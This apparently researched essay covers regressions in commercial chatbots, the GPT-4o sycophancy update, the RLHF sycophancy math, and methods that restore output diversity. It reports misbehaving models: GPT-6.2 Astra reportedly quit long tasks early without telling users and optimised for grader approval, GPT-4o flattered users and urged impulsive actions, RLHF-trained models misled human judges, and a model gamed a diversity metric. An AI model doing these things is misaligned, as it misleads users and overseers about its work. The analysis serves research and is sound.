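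Anthropic also made the third change because of Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. It added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and the line went live with the model on 16 April. During its investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the line in place, and Anthropic deleted it on 20 April.

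A word limit can plausibly make a model's code worse, because a language model works from the text it has already written. Anthropic had observed that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it better at hard problems. The limit was meant to reduce padding, but it may also have removed some of the model's planning.

The three changes affected different users at different times. From outside, they looked like one vague decline.

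### GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026)

OpenAI had strong scores to show for GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest case. *GPT-6.2 Astra 刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (Mo, 2026), a review whose title describes the early criticism as a little unfair, gives its results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. Astra scored 5.2 points more than its predecessor at less than a third of the cost, and 5.5 points more than Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at a twentieth of the cost. But the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second to Fable 5.2 for general intelligence, and its index for coding agents showed no gain over the previous version.

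Within 12 hours of the launch, social media had filled with bad reviews. Zhang (2026), in *深度实测 GPT-6.2*, reports that Theo, a well-known developer, called Astra the worst model OpenAI had ever made, and that the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer found it basically unusable. Critics complained that its answers were too brief and its writing was worse. They also found that it stopped long tasks early and did not tell users when it ran into problems.

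Shumer doesn't seem to dislike every new model. In September, he had recommended the earlier GPT-6 Astra to almost anyone and praised it for answering in plain English (Shumer, 2026, *My GPT-6 Astra Review*).

Even Astra's harshest critics admired its three-dimensional modelling and low cost. Mo describes one developer's test in which Astra built a scene of a fishing boat among glaciers in 41 minutes for $8.20, while Fable 5.2 took nearly two hours and cost $81.10. Zhang was impressed by Astra's three-dimensional pop-up book, which the reader can walk through. But Astra's closing note mentioned SwiftShader, glTF and a DNS failure, terms that would baffle someone who only wanted to try out an idea. A test that grades only the finished scene would miss the difference in quality between the scene and its explanation.

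OpenAI has not published a cause. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens, so some of the brevity was intended. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI tells developers Astra writes more concisely by default and suggests they reconsider old instructions to "be concise". Those instructions, written for wordier models, could make Astra's writing cryptic and may explain some of the complaints. Users could test this by deleting them.

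Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when this is not what the user wanted, and he suspects the training reward is the cause. He gives no experiment to show this. He does quote the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reported that Astra scored 37.6 per cent on the alignment part of the GDPx benchmark, four times the previous best, largely because it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz himself found the model "pretty misaligned". Both findings could be right, since a model can ask permission properly and still misunderstand the job.

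When Altman spoke of making the models "nice to work with", he promised to prioritise this in the next releases. OpenAI thinks some reviewers missed its late changes, which Keverenge says were substantial and came in the last three or four days before launch. Those changes may have fixed some of the faults reviewers found, but they also meant that nobody outside OpenAI had used the final version for more than a few days at launch.

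### Which cases came from optimisation?

Only some of these problems arose because a developer pushed a metric too far or left a quality out of it.

| Case | Cause | Divergence through optimisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, August 2025 | Three bugs | No |
| GPT-5.2's writing | Neglected quality | Probably |
| ChatGPT's goblins | Misdirected reward | Yes |
| Claude Code's shorter reasoning | Product change | No |
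| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | Bug | No |
| Claude Code's length limit | Product change | Borderline |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not established | Possibly |

The goblins are the best-documented example. OpenAI wanted playfulness but rewarded something that often accompanied it, and got more of that instead. If Altman's explanation is right, OpenAI overlooked a quality that people care about when it developed GPT-5.2.

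Claude Code's length limit is harder to classify. Anthropic pursued brevity and approved the new prompt line because its scores held up, so it relied on metrics that had left something out. But people wrote the line, and Anthropic did not train the model or search for the highest-scoring prompt. Trying a thousand prompts and keeping the one that scored best would come much closer to the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

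The cause also determines how quickly a developer can fix the problem. Anthropic withdrew the length limit after four days and restored the longer reasoning by changing a default. OpenAI could remove the goblin reward just as easily, but by then a model already in training had picked up the habit. Anyone investigating a drop in quality should therefore check early whether an older version of the product still works well with the same model. If it does, the model is probably not the cause.

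Users rarely have that information. *Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) describes research by Ben Sghaier, Li, Adams and Hassan on the software that surrounds the model in a coding agent. This software assembles prompts, connects tools and decides how much of the conversation to keep. Developers tend to blame the model when an update makes the agent worse, but Vaughan takes the study to show that the surrounding software is responsible far more often than they assume. All three faults in Claude Code were outside the model.

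### Methods that found the faults

Hands-on testing catches faults that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI's staff noticed the goblins in GPT-5.5's answers as soon as they used it, long before they could have designed a benchmark for them. But hands-on testing can easily miss rare faults. If a bug affects 0.8 per cent of requests at random, a tester who makes 50 requests has a one in three chance of encountering it. For a 95 per cent chance, the tester needs about 370 requests, and still has to recognise the bad answer.

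Testers can also miss faults when they use a different version of the product from customers. Many Anthropic employees worked with a version of Claude Code intended for trying out new features, and Anthropic now wants more of them on exactly the version that customers have. Two experiments obscured the deleted-reasoning bug. One ran only inside the company. The other, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most sessions even when staff tested public versions. Using the public build therefore removes one source of error, but to find this bug, testers would also have needed to leave a session for an hour and come back to it, as customers do.

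Removing prompt instructions line by line is a form of ablation, taking out one part of a system to see what it contributes. The developer runs a set of evaluations with the full prompt, runs them again with each line deleted in turn, and compares the scores. A prompt of 40 lines takes 41 runs. Lines can also interact, and Anthropic found that the length limit caused damage in combination with other prompt changes. If two lines both limit length, deleting only one may change nothing. Testing every pair of 40 lines would take another 780 runs, so a developer would probably test only pairs on the same subject.

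A small drop is easy to miss even when developers run the right evaluation. Suppose the old prompt solves 70 per cent of 1,000 tasks and the new one solves 67 per cent. If the two prompts had faced different tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 points, and a drop of 3 points could easily be luck. If both faced the same tasks, the developer can ignore every task on which they agree. Say the new prompt fails 50 tasks that the old one solved, and solves 20 that the old one failed. If the prompts were equally good, those 70 disagreements would split like coin tosses, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √70, or about 8.4. The actual difference is 30, more than three standard deviations. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) examines how to detect degradation statistically.

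More evaluations also produce more false alarms. If a developer tests 40 harmless lines and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing harmful, about two will appear harmful. Anthropic saw its 3 per cent drop with two models, which makes a false alarm less likely. However, it did not publish the number of tasks.

A reward audit instead starts with a habit someone has noticed in the outputs, then checks which reward favours it by comparing the scores of answers to the same task with and without it. OpenAI could do this because it had kept the answers from training and could examine its reward signals separately. With only a combined score, it could have seen that the model was improving, but not which part of the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins. The method also depends on knowing what to look for, and OpenAI searched for "goblin" only because a researcher had happened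 to notice it. A developer could rely less on luck by listing the words and phrases whose frequency has changed most since the last release and having people read the list.

The remaining safeguard is to release a change slowly. In a gradual rollout, developers give the new version to a small share of users first, then wait through a soak period before giving it to more. This limits the harm from a bad change and leaves some users on the old version for comparison. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable.

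However, gradual release had already failed to catch the three bugs in August 2025, when Anthropic was sending changes to small groups first. How well the comparison detects a bug depends on the signal it uses. Suppose users normally give a thumbs down to 2 per cent of the answers they rate, and a bug raises this to 2.2 per cent. The developer would need about 80,000 rated answers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. An evaluation that looks for a specific symptom, such as Thai characters in an English answer, needs far fewer answers.

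### How much is a complaint worth?

Users complain about almost every popular model, so complaints alone are weak evidence of a fault. Suppose that 20 of 100 releases have a real fault, and that users complain about all 20 and about 72 of the other 80. When users complain about a release, the chance that it has a fault is then 22 per cent, barely above the 20 per cent for all releases. Suppose also that users post an example that others can reproduce for 12 of the faulty releases and 4 of the others. When a release has such an example, the chance of a fault is 75 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Anthropic gave particular credit to users who sent feedback from within the product or posted specific, reproducible examples.

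General impressions are unreliable partly because rising standards, which Chen and colleagues measured, lead to the same complaints as falling quality. Ordinary users can't tell the two apart, because the product, the people complaining and the questions they ask all change at once.

Developers' denials don't settle whether quality has dropped either. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* describes an earlier wave of complaints, in which a popular Reddit post accused Claude of forgetting tasks and struggling with basic code. Anthropic replied that it had made no changes, and neither side could prove its case to the other. In August 2025 the company did confirm a fault, which had affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought this worth noting because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

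Users sometimes notice a real decline in quality but misidentify its cause. Anthropic has denied deliberately making its models worse, and in 2025 it said that it never lowers quality because of heavy demand. But it did deliberately shorten the reasoning in Claude Code. Although the model had not changed, users were right that the product they were paying for did less reasoning.

An investigation that finds little can also be incomplete. In October 2025, OpenAI looked into complaints that Codex was deteriorating. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported no single large problem, only several small ones and some shifts in behaviour. A user, johnzfitch, kept investigating and, according to his or her own account, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, showed in January 2026 that a security measure introduced on 1 October, a month before OpenAI's report, was still causing a regression. He or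 she supplied the cause, a way to reproduce the regression and measurements, and OpenAI's developers fixed it that month. This does not show that the security measure caused most of the original complaints, but the investigation may have overlooked the cause of some of them.

The published cases probably make complaints look more reliable than they are, because a company has little reason to publish a long account of an investigation that found nothing. The cases also come from the companies responsible, which decide what to disclose. An absence of complaints does not prove that a product is sound either, since a user charmed by one mention of a goblin can't see all the other mentions.

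Even a careful comparison of two versions may not show which is better. In 2023, researchers found that ChatGPT's March and June versions behaved differently on several tasks, and journalists asked in headlines whether it was getting dumber. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who worked on such a comparison, says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to tell in general whether a model is improving. It may get better at one task and worse at another, and users who need the second will complain.

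Outsiders can check some complaints by sending the same tasks to a model repeatedly. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes a public tracker that gives models seven coding tasks every four hours, with seven attempts at each. If a model normally solves 70 per cent, the 49 attempts have a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a single round could reveal a collapse but not a loss of 3 per cent. A week of rounds reduces the error to about 1 point, though only for those seven tasks. The tracker would not detect flatter prose. To check for that, users could save a few dozen of their own requests with the original answers, send them again when the product seems worse, and ask someone who doesn't know the dates to choose between the old answers and the new.

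## When is what users like the wrong target?

Many of the faults in Claude and ChatGPT would have done less harm if their developers had listened to users sooner. But in April 2025, OpenAI trained ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o, partly on users' ratings, and the model began to flatter users and encourage bad decisions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory, which carries information from a user's earlier conversations into new ones. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI explained a week later that this signal is often useful because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had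 been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weights of the reward signals can have a large effect on which answer a model gives. OpenAI has not published its weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the main signal scores an honest criticism of a business plan at 0.8 and a flattering answer at 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 30 per cent of the total reward, the criticism scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.62. At 40 per cent, the flattery scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64. If the two answers start out equally likely and β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.01, perfect training would produce the criticism 99.8 per cent of the time in the first case and 12 per cent in the second.

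OpenAI's new version of GPT-4o generally did well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the pre-release tests measured it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later admitted this was "the wrong call".

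The New York Times, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management approved it to prioritise engagement. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, rejects the suspicion that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. He blames a training and evaluation error, and says that the people who train chatbots' behaviour are not thinking about retention. Both accounts could be true, since the people who train a model and the managers who approve it may have different aims.

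The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of flattery. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes one in which ChatGPT told someone that "you just said something deep as hell without flinching". OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

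OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to treat problems of personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing, and in some cases an early trial for volunteers. Under these rules, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. However, the rules still depend on someone's willingness to delay a popular model because of a feeling that is hard to quantify.

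### How preference training increases agreement

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic without any thumbs data. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Suppose a user believes something false, and a share p of the reference model's answers agree with the user while the rest correct the mistake. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the correcting ones, where r is the reward. After perfect training with a KL penalty, the share that agree is

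p′ = p m₁ / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀).

Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ > m₀. Shapira and colleagues express the same condition as a positive covariance between agreement and exp(r/β).

If 20 per cent of answers agree with the user before training, agreeing answers receive a reward of 0.6, correcting ones receive 0.5 and β is 0.1, training raises the share that agree to 40 per cent. A model that is sure of its facts is safer at this β. If only 0.1 per cent of its answers agree at first, the share rises to about 0.3 per cent. But harder optimisation, with β at 0.01, raises it to 96 per cent, so the model's initial confidence gives little protection. Hard optimisation also gives rare, extreme rewards more influence, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if correcting answers score better on average.

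The reward's bias comes from the people who compare answers, and only from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices, the average reward favours agreement when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are positive. That average can be negative even when most choices favour agreement. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs and 1 per cent of the time in a tenth, where agreeing would be absurd, the log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.60 for the tenth. The average is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

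Shapira and colleagues measured how common the bias is using factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Preference training thus made some answers more truthful and others more sycophantic, so an average over all prompts could hide the increase in sycophancy.

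Raters may agree with a false claim because they believe it themselves, and this is most likely when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks that sycophancy probably results from this arrangement. Thumbs data and Arena votes both come from the people who wrote the prompts. Shapira and colleagues also suspect that such labels make models more sycophantic, but they did not test this. A developer could test it by having prompt writers and independent raters judge the same answers, then training one model on each set of labels.

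Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that prevents an increase in sycophancy. If λ = β log(m₁/m₀) is positive, the correction subtracts it from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the first example, λ is 0.1, which cancels the difference in reward and keeps agreement at 20 per cent. The correction does not remove existing sycophancy, and it requires software that can reliably recognise agreement with a false belief.

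### Judges who cannot check the answer

Training on approval could also make wrong answers harder to recognise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories in two set-ups and to write programs in a third. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned a bonus for being right. Across the three set-ups, training raised approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent in one of the story set-ups, and by 18.3 percentage points for programs.

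Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. It cut the stories so short during training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the story at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write answers that sounded correct.

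When Chandna and colleagues repeated one set-up with the full stories, a newer model and written-out reasoning, accuracy rose with the reward, from 49 to 72 per cent. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two set-ups or the human study. Wen told them the limited information was deliberate, because the human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

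The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people. It is better evidence about training in which neither the model nor the judge has the facts. Some users also lack the facts, such as a patient who reads a confident answer about a rare drug and can't check it, so rewarding a model for their approval is a poor way to make it accurate.

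### Warmth and accuracy

People may also like a quality that is harmless in itself but leads to errors. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their meaning. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

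| Question put to the model | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No added context | 7.4 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User expresses admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| User states a false belief | 11 |

The paper's abstract gives error-rate increases of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describe the worst-affected conditions. Warm answers were shorter, but after adjusting for length, error rates were still 7.0 points higher on average. Training three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style changed their error rates by anything from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the warm models' extra errors. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and maths hardly changed, except for the smallest model's knowledge score, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

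Because the rewriting was meant to preserve the facts, the models probably didn't learn the errors from the new examples. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in the human conversations models learn from, people who are being warm often also avoid disagreeing. If so, examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, might teach warmth without the errors. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had smaller and less consistent effects. Commercial training is more elaborate than this experiment, so the size of the effect in deployed chatbots is unknown.

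### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who wrote that GPT-4o had helped them "through anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods of my life". Within days, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said the company would bring the model back. He called the sudden removal "a mistake", according to VentureBeat, and wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than to earlier technology.

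OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose it each day, or about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate. Most users could not choose it, so the figure doesn't show how many wanted to. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that some paying users had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style. Before retiring GPT-4o, it let users choose the tone of its newer models, and in January it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default.

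One reading is that users had lost real expressive quality. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest, some of which described GPT-5 as less creative and less nuanced. About 13 per cent mentioned depending on GPT-4o for work. Altman later admitted that OpenAI had "screwed up" the writing in GPT-5.2, which makes these complaints more credible, although he was referring to a later model.

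The other reading is that users were attached to a model that flattered them. In Lai's sample, 27 per cent of posts expressed a personal attachment, twice as many as mentioned work. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that once people see a model as a partner, they experience its replacement as the end of a relationship, which makes its behaviour harder to correct. An OpenAI employee known as roon wrote that "the long tail of GPT-4o interactions scares me" (reproduced in Kellogg, 2025). But OpenAI had withdrawn the extremely flattering version three months earlier, in April, so users were not asking for that degree of flattery. People can also become attached to a familiar model that tells them the truth.

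The two readings are hard to tell apart in the posts. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used GPT-4o mini to classify 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent cited trust or the relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, and 29 per cent users' rights. Only about a tenth of the posts that mentioned style or quality gave that as their sole reason. Some users might therefore have objected to losing any model without a choice. The posts came from 6,270 accounts that used the protest's hashtag, so they are weak evidence of what other users thought.

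In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) compared the models' answers in 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems. GPT-4o scored 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but more often gave advice that it should have left to professionals.

These scores do not show that users imagined the loss. They came from an LLM judge in the researchers' own product and were close to the top of the scale. The system prompt told every model to be warm, which may have hidden differences in their usual manner. GPT-5-mini was also one of the smaller models of its generation, and empathy is different from humour or skill at writing fiction. The result does suggest that a model some users found colder could be safer for people in danger.

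A blind test could distinguish the two readings. People who want GPT-4o back would supply their own requests and choose between its answers and a newer model's without knowing which is which. Some requests would be for fiction, where there is no belief to flatter, and others would concern disputes in which the user is wrong. A clear preference for GPT-4o's fiction would point to expressive quality, while a preference only for answers that sided with the user would point to flattery. If people showed no preference, they may miss the model's name or their history with it. OpenAI is best placed to run this test because the latest fixed version of GPT-4o it offers outside developers dates from November 2024.

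### Whose judgement should count?

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT whether to spend her savings on opening a café. It could praise her courage or point out that the rent would take half of her income. She may prefer the praise today but wish next year that she had read the warning.

Those who favour immediate preference would count a user's first choice, because she knows what she wants better than a developer does. For a birthday poem or a choice of tone, her reaction is most of what quality means. Developers already measure such reactions with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, votes and A/B tests. But a user who enjoys one compliment may tire of the fiftieth, so even a developer who cares only about enjoyment should ask people about their experience over several weeks.

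A user's considered preference is what she would choose with the relevant facts and time to think. To measure it, a developer could record her first choice between two answers, show her an independent check of both, and ask again a week later. The share of users who change their minds would show how far immediate votes can mislead. Information matters as much as time. Many GPT-4o users had months to reflect and still wanted it back, which supports treating their preference as considered, but reflection alone would not have revealed an error they could not check. People who have already acted on bad advice may also defend it.

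With expert judgement, an accountant would check the rent. This approach suits questions whose answers users can't verify, and it can support a refusal that users dislike. Developers can give experts unlimited time to judge the same answers as ordinary users, then look for features that win users' votes but not the experts'. OpenAI took a step in this direction in October 2025 by adding tests for emotional reliance and mental health, in which language models grade answers against the company's policies. But experts have their own preferences. A clinician may mark down advice that should come from a professional, even when the user can't afford one and is glad to have the advice.

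The last position is that an answer should leave the user better off in the long run. Altman took this view in August 2025, when he said it would be bad if people felt better after talking to ChatGPT but were "unknowingly nudged away from their longer-term well-being", as Storyboard18's *AI dangers* (2025) reports. To measure benefit, a developer could randomly assign willing users to different versions for several months and track goals they had set at the start, such as paying off a debt or finishing a thesis. This would be slow compared with the pace of releases. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so two or three could arrive during a six-month study. The results would also be noisy, because events unrelated to the model affect whether users reach their goals, as when a café fails after the council closes the road.

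Altman suggested that ChatGPT could ask users how they are doing with their short- and long-term goals. That would be easy, but a model that flatters people may also convince them that they are making progress, so somebody else should ask the questions. After the April update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". Satisfaction is easier to measure than benefit, but someone who talks to a chatbot every night instead of seeing friends may be satisfied for years without benefiting.

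A developer can use different standards for different kinds of output. Immediate preference is a reasonable target for style and entertainment, and expert judgement is a reasonable target for facts. For advice about someone's own life, considered preference is the strongest candidate, because it leaves the decision with the user but corrects for haste and missing information. Developers can then run occasional long-term studies to check whether the faster measures predict any benefit.

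The hardest case is an adult who understands that a model flatters, has thought about it, and still wants the model. One protester in Lai's sample wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." More measurement can't settle whether that wish should outweigh a likely harm to the user. A developer could let such users choose the tone while holding every version to the same standard of accuracy, but the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the developer would have to test each tone separately.

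## Which changes to training and sampling restore what was lost?

A developer whose model has become repetitive or flat can limit the training, change the reward or the data, sample answers differently, or give users more control. Most tests of these remedies measure variety, because software can calculate it. Few include readers' judgments of whether the new answers are better.

### Limiting optimisation

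The simplest remedy is early stopping, in which the developer saves the model at intervals during training and keeps the version that does best on a separate measure. This works only if the measure covers the quality at risk. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to invent people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. They kept the version whose outputs most often had the required format. After direct preference optimisation on freshly generated outputs, 99.99 per cent had the right format, but the share of names, places and jobs that were distinct had fallen from 24 to 9 per cent. Part of that fall is due to sample size, since less than half of the original model's outputs were valid and a smaller sample has proportionally fewer repeats.

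A stronger KL penalty also limits how far training can narrow the outputs. In the earlier example of two stories with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the first story's advantage from 22,000-fold to less than threefold. But the penalty also holds back improvements, so developers can't raise β freely, as Lanchantin and colleagues point out.

Changing the form of the penalty may help. The usual KL penalty averages over the answers the new model gives, so an answer it has stopped giving adds almost nothing to the penalty. The reversed form averages over the reference model's answers and grows very large when the new model stops giving one of them. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) reports that a well-chosen penalty helps keep reasoning models' outputs varied. GX-Chen and colleagues show, however, that both forms still tend to concentrate outputs when the penalty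 is weak or when all correct answers earn the same reward.

Developers can also combine several reward models and count only the lowest score. If three reward models give a padded answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and a plain one 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, the padded answer has the higher average but the plain one has the higher minimum. Running several models takes more computing time, and the method fails if all of them overrate padding. People preferred Yang and colleagues' image generators after the generators were trained on three networks at once.

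Finally, a developer can replace a weighted sum of scores with a minimum threshold. Suppose a museum is choosing among three versions of a model that writes audio guides.

| Version | Accuracy (out of 10) | Liveliness (out of 10) | Score with equal weights | Score with 70% on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 7.0 | 7.4 |

With equal weights, the museum gets version B, which is lively but often wrong. With more weight on accuracy, it gets A, the dullest. No choice of weights selects C. If the museum instead requires an accuracy of at least 8 and then picks the liveliest version, it gets C. But someone has to set the threshold, and a model gains nothing from raising its accuracy from 8 to 10.

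### Rewarding variety

DivPO, proposed by Lanchantin and colleagues, adds thresholds to direct preference optimisation. The model writes a pool of answers, and a reward model scores them. If the scores run from 0 to 1 and the developer sets a margin of 30 per cent, answers above 0.7 count as good and answers below 0.3 as poor. The rarest good answer becomes the preferred example and the most common poor answer becomes the rejected one, so the model learns to favour good answers that it seldom gives.

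With DivPO, 54 per cent of the invented names, places and jobs were distinct, compared with 9 per cent under the ordinary method. The 45.6 per cent increase in diversity reported in the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points; the relative increase is more than sixfold.

The benefit was smaller for longer texts. When the task was to list five words for a story, a margin of 30 per cent gave 74.6 per cent more variety than ordinary preference training, but 6.4 per cent lower quality. When the original Llama model turned the words into full stories, these contained only 15 per cent more distinct words, and their quality score was slightly below that of stories from the model before any preference training. A margin of 10 per cent kept about half of the quality gain but gave only 4 per cent more distinct words.

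DARLING puts variety directly into the reward for reinforcement learning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, use

reward = quality × diversity,

where an answer's diversity is the share of the other answers in its group that a classifier judges to have a different meaning. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming. Two are puns on "bug", one is about coffee and one is gibberish. Each pun differs from two of the three other jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. Training makes a joke more likely if its reward is above the group's average, so the last two columns show the distance from that average.

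| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Reward | Distance from average, quality only | Distance from average, DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "bug" pun | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.60 | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| Second "bug" pun | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.53 | +0.15 | +0.03 |
| Coffee joke | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | +0.05 | +0.19 |
| Gibberish | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.45 | −0.31 |

Training now reinforces the coffee joke most strongly, and the gibberish still loses. If the developer had instead added the two scores and given diversity three times the weight of quality, the gibberish would have scored 3.2, above the first pun's 2.9.

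Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way. On NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's answers to a prompt are really different, the original model averaged 5.28. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut this to 2.08, while DARLING raised it to 5.49. DARLING also scored higher on AlpacaEval, with 55.2 against 48.7 for the ordinary method.

Much of that quality gain came from another change in DARLING, which also drops a scaling step that magnifies noise when answers are about equally good. Ordinary training without this step reached 52.6 on AlpacaEval and came within a point of DARLING on a creative-writing test. Its NoveltyBench score was still only 2.28, so the diversity reward clearly improved variety but probably contributed less to quality.

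When a model was rewarded for unusual four-word phrases in maths answers, a cruder measure of diversity, it often gamed the measure by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. DARLING's classifier avoids this by comparing meanings, but one of the paper's examples suggests that the method can add unwanted explanation. A user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says that no reasoning is needed. The original model answers "Amazon" all four times. The DARLING version names three different shops, but adds several lines of justification each time.

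Some methods don't need to measure similarity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by its current probability, so that rare answers count for more. At the optimum, probabilities are proportional to rewards, so the stories with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 would appear 53 and 47 per cent of the time. The weakness is that poor answers keep their share too. If one answer had a reward of 1 and nine others had rewards of 0.2 each, the good one would appear only 36 per cent of the time.

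Another approach is to correct for what the reference model already favours. Suppose one correct method starts out 50 times as common as another, and β is 0.01. By the formula for the optimum, adding β log 50, or about 0.04, to the rarer method's reward would make the two equally likely. The conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives an objective that covers many high-reward answers, and reports that it improves variety with either form of the KL penalty.

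### Training a model to vary on request

Some questions, such as the date of Einstein's birthday, have only one right answer, so MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), trains a model to vary its answers only when asked. During training, the system prompt gives the model a role numbered 1 to 6 without describing it. The model answers the same request in each role, and each answer earns a diversity reward based on its distance from the most similar of the other five. An answer gets this reward only if its quality passes a threshold, which depends on how well the original model did on the same request. When the prompt doesn't include a role, the model gives a single answer as usual.

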